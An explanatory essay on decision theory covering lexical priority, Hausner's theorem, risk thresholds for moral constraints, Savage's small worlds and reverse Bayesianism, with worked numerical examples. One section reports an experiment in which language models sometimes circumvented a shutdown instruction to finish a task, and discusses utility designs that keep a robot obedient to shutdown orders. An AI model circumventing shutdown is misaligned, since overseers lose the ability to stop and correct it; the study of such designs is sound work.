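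A finite penalty can work better when the gains it has to outweigh are limited. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) discusses the view that no number of mild headaches is as bad as the death of an innocent person, and mentions a proposal by Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach on which each further headache matters less than the one before. If the first has a utility of −1, the second −1/2, the third −1/4 and so on, the total never reaches −2. A death with a utility of −2 is then worse than any number of headaches.

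Under risk, −2 is far too small a penalty, because a 40% chance of a death would score −0.8, which is better than the −1 for one headache. If a death has a utility of −2000 instead, preventing one headache justifies a risk of death only below 1 in 2000, and preventing any number of headaches never justifies a risk of 1 in 1000 or more. This utility function satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and comes close to how many people treat small risks. The drawback, as Martin Smith points out, is that it values different people's wellbeing differently. The tenth person's headache counts for 1/512 as much as the first person's, though it hurts just as much.

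An infinite penalty rules out every trade-off, but it also makes every risk of incurring it equally bad. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three cures for a fatal disease, which have a 20%, a 1% and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so all three drugs tie and the doctor may prescribe any of them. For the same reason, a one in a billion risk of death ranks equally with a 99% risk, and one death ranks equally with two.

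The rule therefore gives no guidance when every option carries some risk of killing, which is nearly always the case. When one option carries no such risk, the rule requires choosing it, however large the finite loss.

### Lexical priority and Hausner's theorem

Lexical priority still ranks a smaller risk above a larger one. It replaces the single utility with a list of utilities and compares options on the first entry, then on the second if the first entries tie, and so on. If a death has utility (−1, 0) and a headache has utility (0, −1), the doctor's three drugs have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the third is best. A million headaches, at (0, −1,000,000), are still better than one certain death.

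Von Neumann and Morgenstern mentioned the possibility of such a theory, and Melvin Hausner worked it out in 1954. For finitely many outcomes, as Shakerinava and colleagues restate his theorem, preferences among lotteries are complete, transitive and independent if and only if there are utility functions u₁, …, u_d such that

L ≽ M exactly when (EU₁(L), …, EU_d(L)) ≥ (EU₁(M), …, EU_d(M)),

where ≥ compares the two lists entry by entry in order. If the preferences are also continuous, one entry is enough. We can change the zero and unit of each entry without affecting the ranking. We can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one, because the later entry matters only when the earlier ones tie.

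The captain's preferences show how continuity fails. Suppose a safe, fast crossing is worth (0, 12), a day in port (0, 2) and a killing (−1, 0). Continuity requires some mixture of the crossing and the killing to be exactly as good as the day in port. If the crossing has probability p, the mixture is worth (p − 1, 12p). When p is below 1, the first entry is negative, so the mixture is worse than the day in port. When p is 1, the mixture is better.

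No single number can replace the list, even if we don't rank acts by an average. Suppose each act has a risk between 0 and 1 and a second entry of either 0 or 1, and we could give every such act a number so that better acts get higher numbers. At each level of risk, some fraction would lie between the numbers for the two acts. These gaps couldn't overlap, because any act with a lower risk beats any act with a higher risk, so each level of risk would have a different fraction. That is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions.

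Under lexical priority, the second entry matters only when the first entries tie exactly. If one route has a risk of 1 in a million and another has a risk of 1.0001 in a million, the captain has to take the safer route even if it adds ten hours to the crossing. Exact ties are rare outside invented examples, so in effect she has only one objective. Martin Smith gives the example of a short drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. If the drive has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, it scores (−0.0000001, 0), which ranks below leaving any number of headaches untreated.

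### Rewards with two entries

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries an agent's utility needs, but Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple case that needs two. They add an unsafe outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery with no chance of it. They also assume that Hausner's three axioms hold for all lotteries, that continuity holds for lotteries over safe outcomes, and that the agent prefers some safe outcomes to others. They prove that preferences meet these conditions exactly when they can be represented by giving each safe outcome o the utility (0, v(o)) and the unsafe outcome the utility (−1, 0), where v is an ordinary utility function.

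The theorem extends to Markov decision processes if the agent is memoryless, meaning that past events don't affect its preferences about what comes next. An event may, however, be terminal, so that nothing after it matters. For any other event t followed by a history h,

u(t followed by h) = (u₁(h), (1 + u₁(h))r(t) + γ(t)u₂(h)),

where r(t) is a reward and γ(t) is a positive multiplier. For example, suppose the captain earns 5 on a safe trip and then makes a trip with a 10% risk of killing someone, which otherwise earns 8. The later trip is worth (−0.1, 7.2). With γ = 1, the two trips together are worth (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 7.2), or (−0.1, 11.7).

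The factor 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that nobody dies later. It multiplies the 5 already earned because the theorem treats all unsafe histories as equally bad. A death after a profitable season is as bad as a death on the first day, so earlier profit counts only if the season ends safely. This simplifies the mathematics, but an agent who cares how many people die would need a first entry that reflects the number of deaths.

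The theorem concerns an agent whose preferences must cover every possible environment. In a single known environment, one reward function may be enough, as Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose any two available policies have either the same risk of death or risks that differ by at least 0.01, and their total rewards differ by at most 100. With a penalty above 10,000 for a death, the safer policy always scores higher, and rewards decide only between policies with equal risk. Exact ties in risk are also easier to find in such models. In one of their examples, each hazardous square on a map carries the same 10% risk, so a path with more reward can be preferred without being safer.

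### A shutdown order

Benavoli and colleagues argue that artificial agents need utilities of this kind, which they call *non-Archimedean* because no number of small gains adds up to a large one. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction to finish a task. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown its user has ordered and never shuts itself down when the user wants it on. Its preferences between tasks should also not depend on whether it shuts down, and its preferences about shutting down should not depend on the task.

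The last condition makes the robot's utility the sum of two terms, one for whether it shuts down or stays on and one for the task. If the first term were fixed, it would reward either shutting down or staying on, whatever the user said. The term therefore has to depend on the user's instruction and include a bonus for obeying.

Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and obedience earns a bonus of 25. The bonus ensures that the robot obeys when disobeying would let it complete one or two extra tasks, but not when disobeying would let it complete three. No finite bonus ensures obedience for every number of extra tasks. With an infinite bonus, all the obedient options tie, so the utility function no longer ranks them by how well the robot does its work. Lexical priority ranks options by obedience first and uses tasks only to break ties.

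The argument against finite bonuses assumes that the total value of extra tasks can grow without limit. If each further task were worth half as much as the last, the total would stay below 20, and a bonus of 25 would always be enough. The case for lexical priority is therefore strongest if the tasks are equally valuable.

Benavoli and colleagues recognise that the approach is harder to apply to vaguer rules. A robot whose first priority is "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive could kill someone. They consider a shutdown order easier to handle because it is clear and its effects are easier to plan for. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot shuts down. But small risks can cause problems with shutdown orders too. If the robot has a one in a billion chance of missing an order and could halve that chance by checking the button all day,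 then under strict lexical priority it would do so and never start work.

### The two skiers

Huemer (2010) warns in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that, under risk, absolute rules may become irrelevant to real decisions or absurdly demanding, or may permit each of two acts while forbidding doing both.

A ban only on acts that are certain to kill is too permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a physician can treat a minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first will probably relieve it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the physician can't tell which is which. Given what she knows, neither is certain to kill, so the ban allows her to pick one of those two at random. A ban on every risk of killing is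 too strict, since it rules out even driving to the pharmacy. The obvious compromise is to forbid an act only if its risk of killing exceeds some threshold.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) argue that this compromise fails. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose the rule against killing the innocent permits shooting him if the chance that he is innocent is at most 5%.

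Now suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group of ten, and each independently has a 3% chance of being innocent. The rule allows a marksman to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.97², or 5.91%, so the rule forbids shooting both. If it is permissible to shoot each skier whatever happens to the other, it seems that shooting both should be permissible. Whether the marksman may fire the second shot depends on whether we count it as a separate act or as part of a pair. The ferry owner's cap raised a similar question about how long a period it should cover. If the ceiling applies to the pair, the marksman has to leave one group of ten to die, and the rule gives no basis for choosing which.

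Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a rule called Filtered Maximization. The agent assigns "duty value" to outcomes, rejects acts whose expected duty value is too low, and maximises ordinary expected value among the rest. Ordinary value can therefore affect the choice even when acts are not exactly tied on duty value. But suppose killing an innocent person has a duty value of −1 and the agent rejects anything below −0.05. A shot with a 3% chance of killing an innocent person has an expected duty value of −0.03 and is permitted, but two such shots evaluated together have −0.06 and are rejected. A theory of this form still needs a rule for which acts to evaluate together.

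### Protecting each person separately

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) replies that constraints on killing protect individual people. On this view, each skier has a claim against being shot if he is too likely to be innocent, but the pair has no separate claim based on the chance that at least one of them is innocent. Neither skier has more than a 3% chance of being innocent, so the marksman may shoot both.

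This explains why adding up the risks was a mistake in the skiers' case, but the problem remains when both risks fall on the same person. If the captain's deckhand faces a 3% risk of death on each of two trips, his total risk is 5.91%, and the rule again permits each trip but not the pair. Protecting people separately can also be too permissive. Suppose a manoeuvre is certain to crush exactly one of 100 people in the hold, and the captain doesn't know which. Each person's risk is 1%, which is below the ceiling, so the rule permits the manoeuvre even though she knows it will kill someone. A defender could add a limit on total expected deaths, but the marksman's two shots would then count together again.

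Lazar doesn't use a ceiling. His theory keeps expected utility theory's claims that we can compare the reasons bearing on an act, within each dimension of strength, and that we should weight each reason in proportion to its probability. He objects to ignoring small probabilities because which possibilities we ignore would then depend on how we divide them up. A firefighter who ignores anything below 1% could ignore a dangerous change in the weather by splitting it into many exact combinations of wind speed and temperature, each less than 1% likely.

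If small risks of wrongdoing deserve less than proportional weight, Lazar would build that into the utilities. He thinks that when a soldier kills an innocent person, the killing is worse the more likely it was beforehand that the victim was innocent, because taking a greater risk shows the victim less respect. For example, if the badness of killing an innocent person at risk p is 10,000p, the expected badness is p × 10,000p, or 10,000p². The expected badness is 9 for a 3% risk and 0.01 for a 0.1% risk, so a thirtieth of the risk has only 1/900 of the expected badness.

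With this formula, the penalty for shooting both skiers is 18 if we count each victim separately, and about 34.9 if we treat the pair as one act with a risk of 5.91%. Lazar's appeal to respect for the victim favours counting separately. His approach avoids sudden changes at a ceiling, but it gives up the absolute ban, since a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty and justify killing. Lazar would probably accept this, since he thinks saving ten people can justify killing two.

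### Ignoring negligible risks

Lee-Stronach's *Moral Priorities under Risk* (2018) keeps lexical priority but tries to stop tiny risks from outweighing every lesser concern. According to Martin Smith, who builds on it, Lee-Stronach excludes from the model any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold can vary with the moral stakes and the time available. If it is 1 in 5 million, the fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy is excluded. The drive then scores (0, 0), which beats the friend's headache at (0, −1).

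Smith prefers to keep such outcomes in the model and ignore them only when calculating expected utilities, because new evidence can make them important. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the threshold is 0.001, so the third is negligible. If the agent then learns that the first didn't happen, the third's probability rises to 0.01 and it is no longer negligible, so the model needs to have included it.

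Both versions depend on how finely the model divides the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical-looking pills, all painkillers except 10 that are poisoned. If "a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, which is high enough to count. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the agent can ignore all ten and hand a pill to her friend.

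Grouping outcomes that are equally bad doesn't help. If the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people and so on up to ten, the outcomes are not equally bad, so the agent has to separate them and may ignore every one. Making the pills more deadly would then make handing one over permissible. If we instead separate all 10 million pills, every outcome falls below the threshold, leaving no outcomes to average.

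Lee-Stronach proposes comparing each outcome's probability with that of the act's most likely outcome. Under this rule, at least one outcome is never negligible. If each pill counts as a separate outcome, none is negligible, because all are equally likely. But if the painkillers are grouped into one outcome and the poisoned pills stay separate, each poisoned pill is almost 10 million times less likely than the painkiller outcome, and the agent can ignore it. Smith shows that, under general assumptions, further subdividing outcomes can always change the answer in this way.

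### Two conceptions of risk

Smith's own solution measures risk in two ways. He uses probability to weight outcomes in the expected utilities and *normic* risk to determine which outcomes to ignore. An outcome's normic risk depends on how much explanation it would need if it happened. A fatal accident on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need an explanation, such as a sudden blackout or tampered brakes, while drawing a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not.

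To apply the model, the agent takes four steps:

1. Rate each outcome's abnormality, from 0 for a normal result of the act to higher whole numbers for outcomes that would need more explanation.
2. Set aside outcomes whose rating exceeds a threshold.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculate the expected utility for each entry in the list.
4. Compare the lists in order, as with ordinary lexical priority.

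The abnormality rating of "X or Y" is the lower of the ratings for X and Y, because explaining either one explains why "X or Y" is true. Dividing an outcome into smaller parts therefore can't make all the parts more abnormal than the whole. In Smith's example, someone spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward, with an 80% chance of infection. Her chance of infection in any particular second is tiny, but becoming infected in that second would need no special explanation, so she can't ignore that possibility. Every act has at least one normal outcome, so the agent never has to set aside all of an act's outcomes. Smith also proves that once the outcomes are divided finely enough, dividing them further doesn't change the result.

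The same rule answers Jackson and Smith's objection. If the evidence against each of the two skiers is strong enough that his innocence would need a lot of explaining, then "at least one of them is innocent" needs as much explanation as the less surprising of "the first is innocent" and "the second is innocent". So if the marksman may ignore the chance of killing an innocent person for each skier, he may also ignore it for the pair. If the evidence is only that 97% of skiers on that slope are murderers, a skier's innocence needs no explanation, and the marksman may not shoot even one.

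This protection against adding up risks can also make a probable outcome count as negligible. If ten million short drives each have a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, there is about a 63% chance of at least one death. The rule for "or" makes that death as negligible as a death on a single drive, at least if no drive affects another. Smith admits that this result is troubling. He suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, and says that agents may ignore negligible risks but don't have to. Because ignoring them is optional, the theory gives less guidance. In the pharmacy case, it permits the drive but leaves open whether staying at home is permissible.

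The model can also rank the more dangerous of two acts higher. It permits the drive, which has a 1 in 10 million risk of killing someone, but forbids giving someone a pill from a pile in which one pill in a billion is poisoned, although that risk is a hundred times smaller. Someone who wants to avoid killing people would presumably choose the smaller risk. The model is more convincing as an account of which risks people feel responsible for.

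### Crossing a street for $10

These theories of lexical priority all give up continuity, so a good argument for continuity would count against them. The usual argument comes from everyday life, and Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's encyclopedia entry on decision theory gives an example. Many people say they would refuse any chance of losing their life, however small, in exchange for an otherwise certain $10. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk that a car will kill them. This suggests that they do accept a risk of death for money when the risk is small enough.

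If crossing to gain $10 adds a 1 in 10 million risk of death, and a person who knows this still wants to cross, then death is only finitely bad for her, at most about 10 million times as bad as gaining $10 is good.

The argument holds only if crossing the street adds some risk. A person who stays on the pavement may also be hit by a car, and one who puts safety first would cross if the other side were slightly safer. Someone may also cross without thinking about the danger, in which case her behaviour is weak evidence of what she would prefer on reflection. The example also concerns only her own life. She may risk that for $10 and still refuse any risk of killing someone else, though the drive to the pharmacy suggests that most people accept small risks to others too.

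Martin Smith objects that the two choices aren't equivalent. A death while crossing a quiet street would need an explanation, unlike a death in an explicit lottery, so someone can reasonably cross the street but refuse the lottery. In expected utility theory, the two choices are equivalent if they have the same probabilities and prizes. But using the theory to prove them equivalent would be circular, because continuity is one of its axioms.

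The reply shows that crossing the street doesn't commit anyone to accepting the lottery, but not that refusing the lottery is wise. Suppose the lottery's chance of death is 1 in a billion and the crossing's is 1 in 10 million. A person who crosses but refuses the lottery is a hundred times more likely to die for her $10 than if she had accepted the lottery and not crossed, even though both choices risk the same outcome, death.

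## Small worlds and possibilities nobody foresaw

Someone deciding whether to cross a street for $10 thinks about the traffic and the money, and ignores almost everything else that could happen to her that day. Savage's theory, taken literally, describes a person who makes only one decision in her life, which is how to live in every circumstance she might ever meet. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to expect this of anyone. His reason was that no human being could come close to working out such a policy, not that she might regret it later.

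### Two proverbs

The number of plans grows very quickly with the number of days they cover. Suppose the ferry captain hears a good or a bad forecast each morning and then picks one of her three acts. A plan for one day names an act for each forecast, so there are 3², or nine, plans. By the second morning she could have heard four sequences of forecasts, so a two-day plan adds four choices to the first day's two, and there are 3⁶, or 729, plans. There are almost 4.8 million plans for three days and about 10¹²¹ for a week, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

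Savage described the problem with two proverbs and thought there was some truth in both. "Look before you leap" recommends choosing a whole plan in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" recommends leaving later choices for later. His theory formalises looking before leaping, but people can do this only within a problem they have cut down to a manageable size, which he called a *small world*. He had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought it took judgement and experience, though in practice people mostly agree on the choice.

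Later writers disagree about what makes a world small. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if it is always feasible to look before you leap. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) instead calls a world small if its structure is fully known, and large if the agent may have failed to anticipate something relevant. Chess is small only by the second definition. Its rules determine every possible position, so nothing unforeseen can happen, but nobody can examine every line of play, and Savage gave it as an example of a task beyond human planning. The obstacle in chess is computation, whereas a picnic can also be affected by events that nobody thought to list, which a faster computer wouldn't identify.

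### How to build a small world

Savage gave the example of a man named Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible, each for $1,000, or keep his money. How well each choice turns out depends on later events, even though Jones seems to be choosing between three certain outcomes. The convertible is more fragile, and he will be glad he bought it only if he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm. If someone in his family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the money. If prices rise sharply, he will be glad to own either car. Savage concluded that what people treat as consequences are really uncertain prospects, and that a true consequence may be an idealisation nobody can even approximate.

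He therefore defined a small world in terms of a *grand world*, which leaves out nothing that matters to the agent:

- A small-world state is a set of grand-world states. "A fuel shortage" includes shortages with and without an illness in the family.
- A small-world consequence is a grand-world act. "Owning the convertible" leads to different results depending on the weather, Jones's health and the price of fuel.
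- A small-world act assigns one of these uncertain prospects to each small-world state. An example is a raffle ticket that gives Jones the convertible if there is a shortage and nothing otherwise.

Savage admitted that this was still a simplification. A cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases, and he used the best of those purchases to represent the whole set.

### A wrong probability from consistent preferences

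A small world can satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks a fuel shortage has a probability of 0.5. Owning a car adds 2 to his utility if there is a shortage and 3 if there isn't, so it adds 2.5 on average. His small world has only two prizes, a car and no car, and its states combine "shortage" or "no shortage" with the results of many coin tosses.

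His preferences satisfy the postulates. The ordering axiom and the sure-thing principle carry over from the grand world. A car is better than no car in every state, so state neutrality holds. The axiom about changing the prize holds trivially because there are only two prizes, and the coin tosses provide events as improbable as needed.

We can now measure his probability of a shortage in the usual way. A ticket that wins a car if there is a shortage is worth 0.5 × 2, or 1. A ticket that wins a car with probability d, decided by coin tosses, is worth 2.5d. He is indifferent between them when d is 0.4, so by Savage's definition a shortage has a probability of 0.4. In general, if h and g are two prizes and h is better, the probability that the small world gives to an event B is

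Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the agent's real probability, E(h − g) is the average advantage of h over g, and E(h − g | B) is its average advantage given B.

| | Shortage | No shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's real probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Utility that a car really adds | 2 | 3 |
| Probability in the small world | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Utility that a car adds in the small world | 2.5 | 2.5 |

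Multiplying each probability by the utility below it gives 1 for a shortage and 1.5 for no shortage, with both the real figures and the small-world ones. Jones therefore makes the right choice between any two tickets that pay in cars. Savage proved, to his surprise, that the utilities in such a model are always correct, in the sense that each prize gets its expected utility in the grand world, so only the probabilities can be wrong.

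The error does harm when Jones uses the 0.4 in another decision. Suppose storing fuel would lower his utility by 4.5 but add 10 if there is a shortage. With the correct shortage probability of 0.5, storing fuel would raise his utility by 0.5 on average. Using 0.4, he calculates an average loss of 0.5, so he doesn't store any.

This is another form of the state-dependent utility problem, since the car is worth less in a shortage, but here the simplification causes it. Jones may care only about where he travels and how comfortably, and value each trip the same in every state. The car's value still varies because "a car" doesn't specify whether he can drive it.

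A second kind of prize may expose the mistake. Suppose a holiday would add 1 to his utility whether or not there is a shortage. If the prize is a car, he would rather bet on a coin-toss event with a probability of 0.45 (worth 1.125) than on a shortage (worth 1). If the prize is a holiday, he would rather bet on a shortage (worth 0.5) than on the coin-toss event (worth 0.45). This reversal violates the axiom that the prize shouldn't affect which event an agent prefers to bet on. But a second car that added 4 in a shortage and 6 otherwise wouldn't expose the mistake, because its value varies in the same proportion as the first car's. Savage's own mathematical example also used multiples of a single prize, so every bet in it implied the same wrong probabilities.

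### Savage's test

Savage called a small world a *microcosm* if it satisfies the postulates and its probabilities match the agent's real ones. If it satisfies the postulates but the probabilities may not match, he called it a *pseudo-microcosm*. To tell the two apart, he used the condition

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

for any prizes f and g and any event B with a positive probability. In words, learning which small-world event has occurred must not change the average advantage of one prize over another. Jones's model fails, because a car's advantage is 2 given a shortage and 2.5 overall. If the postulates already hold, it is enough to check a single pair of prizes that aren't equally good.

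However, to apply the test Jones has to know how much a car would be worth to him in a shortage, averaged over everything else that might be going on. To calculate that, he needs the probabilities and utilities of the grand world, which he built the small world to avoid. He can't work it out from his choices among small-world tickets either, because they fit both sets of figures in the table. Savage conceded that nobody could verify the condition without taking the grand world "much too seriously".

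Savage found some comfort in prizes that are worth the same in every grand-world state. Two such prizes would pass automatically, and Gaifman and Liu later reduced the number of constant acts in Savage's theorem to two. But an agent still needs some conception of the grand world to judge that a prize is constant across it. Savage said a conversation with Francesco Brambilla had forced him to admit this.

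In some cases the condition seems obviously true. The number on a ball drawn from a lottery drum may decide who wins a car, but it doesn't affect how much anyone would enjoy the car. Savage thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real one, though he regarded the lack of a usable test as a reason for caution. His confidence seems justified for lottery drums but less so for fuel shortages, storms and illnesses, which people insure against because such events change what other things are worth.

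### Binmore's objection and the Bayesian reply

Binmore argues that Bayesian decision theory, which he traces to Savage, is valid only in small worlds. His argument depends on where an agent's probabilities come from. On his reading of Savage, the agent begins with gut feelings. She asks what she would believe after each course of events she might experience, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent.

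Suppose the captain's first impression is that a storm has probability 0.3. She also thinks the barometer will fall with probability 0.4, and that the probability of a storm would be 0.6 if it fell and 0.2 if it stayed steady. These opinions are inconsistent, because her judgements about the barometer imply a storm probability of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. If she trusts those judgements more than her first impression, she should raise the 0.3 to 0.36. If the barometer then falls, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.6, which she had already decided. Binmore calls the rule a mere bookkeeping tool for this reason.

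An agent can finish this process only if she can consider in advance everything she might learn. Binmore says that financial experts couldn't do this before the crisis of 2007–2008, and neither could Isaac Newton, whom nobody blames for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light don't simply add. After such a surprise, an agent may sensibly rethink which of two old hypotheses is more likely. If she had to follow Bayes' rule, she would be bound to opinions she formed without considering what has now happened. Binmore thinks Savage was referring to this process when he restricted his theory to small worlds. This reading is a reconstruction, since Savage's passage is about planning and doesn't mention adjusting gut feelings, but the objection doesn't depend on whether Savage meant this.

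Bayesians reply that an agent can always refine her model, as the captain did when she split "storm" according to whether her hull would hold. Savage gave reasons to think that when a small world fails to satisfy the postulates, a slightly larger one usually will. An agent can also check a particular decision without modelling the grand world. The captain can add whatever detail worries her most and see whether her choice changes.

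This reply works well for known complications, though refining the outcomes creates a problem in Savage's theory. Jones could correct his probability by distinguishing "a car with fuel" from "a car without fuel". But he would then have to rank the constant act that gives him a car with fuel even when a shortage leaves none for sale. That act is as impossible as the captain's calm crossing in a storm.

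Jeffrey's theory handles changes of detail better, because its formula gives a car the same desirability whether Jones averages over two levels of fuel supply or twenty, as long as the figures for the two levels are themselves correct averages. Joyce thinks a theory must apply to the small-world decisions people really face. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), he faults David Lewis's causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, for not applying to them. The paper proposes a variant that is meant to.

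The reply is much weaker against surprises, since an agent can't add a detail that hasn't occurred to her. Bayesians sometimes answer that enough evidence will correct a poor starting point, but Binmore points out that the theorems behind this claim assume a finite list of states, each with a positive initial probability. A state that nobody listed has no initial probability to increase. Binmore still accepts Bayesian statistics when the starting probabilities have a good record in similar problems, and Bayesian methods in game theory, where the rules fix the list of states. He rejects only the claim that rational learning always consists of applying Bayes' rule.

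### An argument by analogy

Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences in them, rather than taking them from a complete model already in their minds. On this view, an expected utility analysis is an argument that compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a game of chance. The comparison may not be convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better.

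This explains what went wrong for Jones. In a casino, the value of a prize doesn't depend on which card comes up, and Savage's test requires this independence. The analogy is good for the captain if she has records of a thousand similar evenings and her passengers want the same things in any weather. It is poor for a town deciding whether to replace its ferry with a bridge, because the bridge may change who lives there and what they want. Shafer's view sets no standard for how good the analogy has to be, but a person can judge the analogy by comparing the two cases, without describing the grand world.

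The decision analyst Simon French has proposed a different change, working in several small worlds in parallel instead of one. The captain might use one model to compare a storm with rolls of a die, another to compare kinds of crossing, and a third to combine the results and choose a route. Each model can then be simple, and she never has to consider all her acts, prizes and events at once. But if she measures the probability of a storm in one model and uses it in another, she assumes that the change of setting makes no difference. Jones made that assumption when he took a probability from bets on cars and used it to decide about storing fuel. With parallel models, he would at least have two answers to compare, 0.4 from bets paid in cars and 0.5 from bets paid in holidays, and he could see from the disagreement that something was wrong.

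### Discovering a new state

Suppose the captain considers only calm weather and storms, and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Her mate then mentions fog, which hadn't occurred to her. She can't apply Bayes' rule, because it only redistributes probability among states already on her list.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation in 2013. If two acts have the same consequence as each other in every newly discovered state, the agent must rank them as she did before the discovery. Karni and Vierø also assume that her attitude to known risks doesn't change.

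Before the captain thought of fog, a $100 bet on a storm was as good for her as a $100 bet on "calm, and the die shows 1 to 4", since 0.6 × 4/6 is 0.4. Both bets pay nothing in fog, so she must remain indifferent between them. The probability of a storm must therefore still be two thirds of the probability of calm weather. If she gives fog a probability of 0.2, the remaining 0.8 divides into 0.48 for calm and 0.32 for a storm. If she later rules out fog, Bayes' rule returns her to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why Karni and Vierø call their theory *reverse Bayesianism*.

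The discovery can change her decision. Suppose that in fog sailing direct is worth −10, the sheltered route 1 and staying in port 2.

| Act | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sail direct | 5.2 | 2.16 |
| Sheltered route | 3.6 | 3.08 |
| Stay in port | 2 | 2 |

The rule doesn't determine the 0.2, which she has to get from the mate's experience or her own judgement. The rule's result also depends on what she meant by "calm". If she meant "anything except a storm", the 0.6 always included foggy days. Fog then subdivides an old state, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.4 and that of clear, calm weather falls to 0.4. She may never have decided which she meant, since she hadn't thought of fog.

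### When the old ratios should change

The mention of fog gave the captain no reason to reconsider how likely a storm was compared with calm weather. Steele and Stefánsson object that other discoveries do give such a reason. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she has told him she is working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that the pair may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He should then consider an affair less likely relative to the possibility that the two are just good friends.

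Numbers make it easier to see what the rule gets wrong. On an ordinary evening, the captain thinks a storm has a probability of 0.1. She believes the fishing boats come home early on 90% of evenings before a storm but only 15% of evenings before calm weather. Tonight they come home early, so her probability of a storm rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.135), or 0.4.

Her mate now mentions that there may be a festival in town, which would bring every boat home early whatever the weather. She had never thought of festivals, but puts the chance of one tonight at one in four. The probability of an early return is then 0.925 before a storm and 0.3625 before calm weather, so the probability of a storm should fall to about 0.22. But the possibility of a festival only subdivides her two old states and adds nothing outside them, so the ratio-preserving rule keeps the probability of a storm at 0.4.

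One could defend the rule by applying it to the probabilities she had before she saw the boats. Thinking of festivals gives her no reason to change the original 0.9 and 0.1. If she keeps those, adds the possibility of a festival and then considers the boats again, she gets 0.22.

This repair works whenever the agent can separate her evidence from her earlier opinions, but often she can't. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone wonders whether a foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy, then realizes that the difficulty of the language also matters. She has long known that the cinema's owner has simple tastes, so she expects easy dialogue. She associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. To save the rule, we would have to go back to what she believed before she knew anything about the owner. In general, we would need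 opinions that she held before she had any relevant evidence, and few people have such opinions. The rule seems best as a default for discoveries like fog, which have no bearing on the old comparison. The agent has to judge whether a discovery is of this kind, and the axioms don't help her.

### Leaving room for surprises

Binmore's own rule gives a newly discovered possibility a lower and an upper probability. Suppose the captain's old events were "storm", at 0.4, and "no storm", at 0.6, and she now realises that some days without a storm are foggy. The largest old event that lies wholly within "fog" is the impossible event, so fog has a lower probability of 0. The smallest old event that contains it is "no storm", so its upper probability is 0.6. Binmore evaluates a bet using an average of the two. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.3. He prefers the geometric mean, the square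 root of their product, partly because it builds in an aversion to ambiguity. Here it is 0, so a bet on fog would be worthless to her. That is extremely cautious when her mate has seen fog many times, but Binmore intends the rule for immediately after a surprise, when she has only her old probabilities to go on.

An agent can also prepare before she discovers anything, by adding a state called "something I haven't thought of". The captain can't assign utilities to her acts in this state, because she doesn't know what would happen in it. But she can calculate how much better the sheltered route would have to be in that state to change her choice. Without a surprise, sailing direct has an expected utility of 5.2 and the sheltered route 3.6. If she gives a surprise a probability of 0.05, sailing direct remains better unless the sheltered route would do better by more than 0.95 × 1.6/0.05, or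 30.4, when something unforeseen happens. Her utilities for everything she has thought of range only from −5 to 12, so the surprise would have to be far worse than a dangerous crossing. At a probability of 0.2, the difference only has to exceed 6.4, which is less than the difference of 11 that fog makes. To choose between 0.05 and 0.2, she could look through her log and count how many past crossings went wrong for a reason she hadn't considered when she left port.

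## The cost of thinking

The captain can list every state and still not know what follows from her own list. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with his postulates, she would have to work out the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. The journal misprinted the passage, and it is known mainly through the philosopher Ian Hacking's report. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

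### A bet on a digit of π

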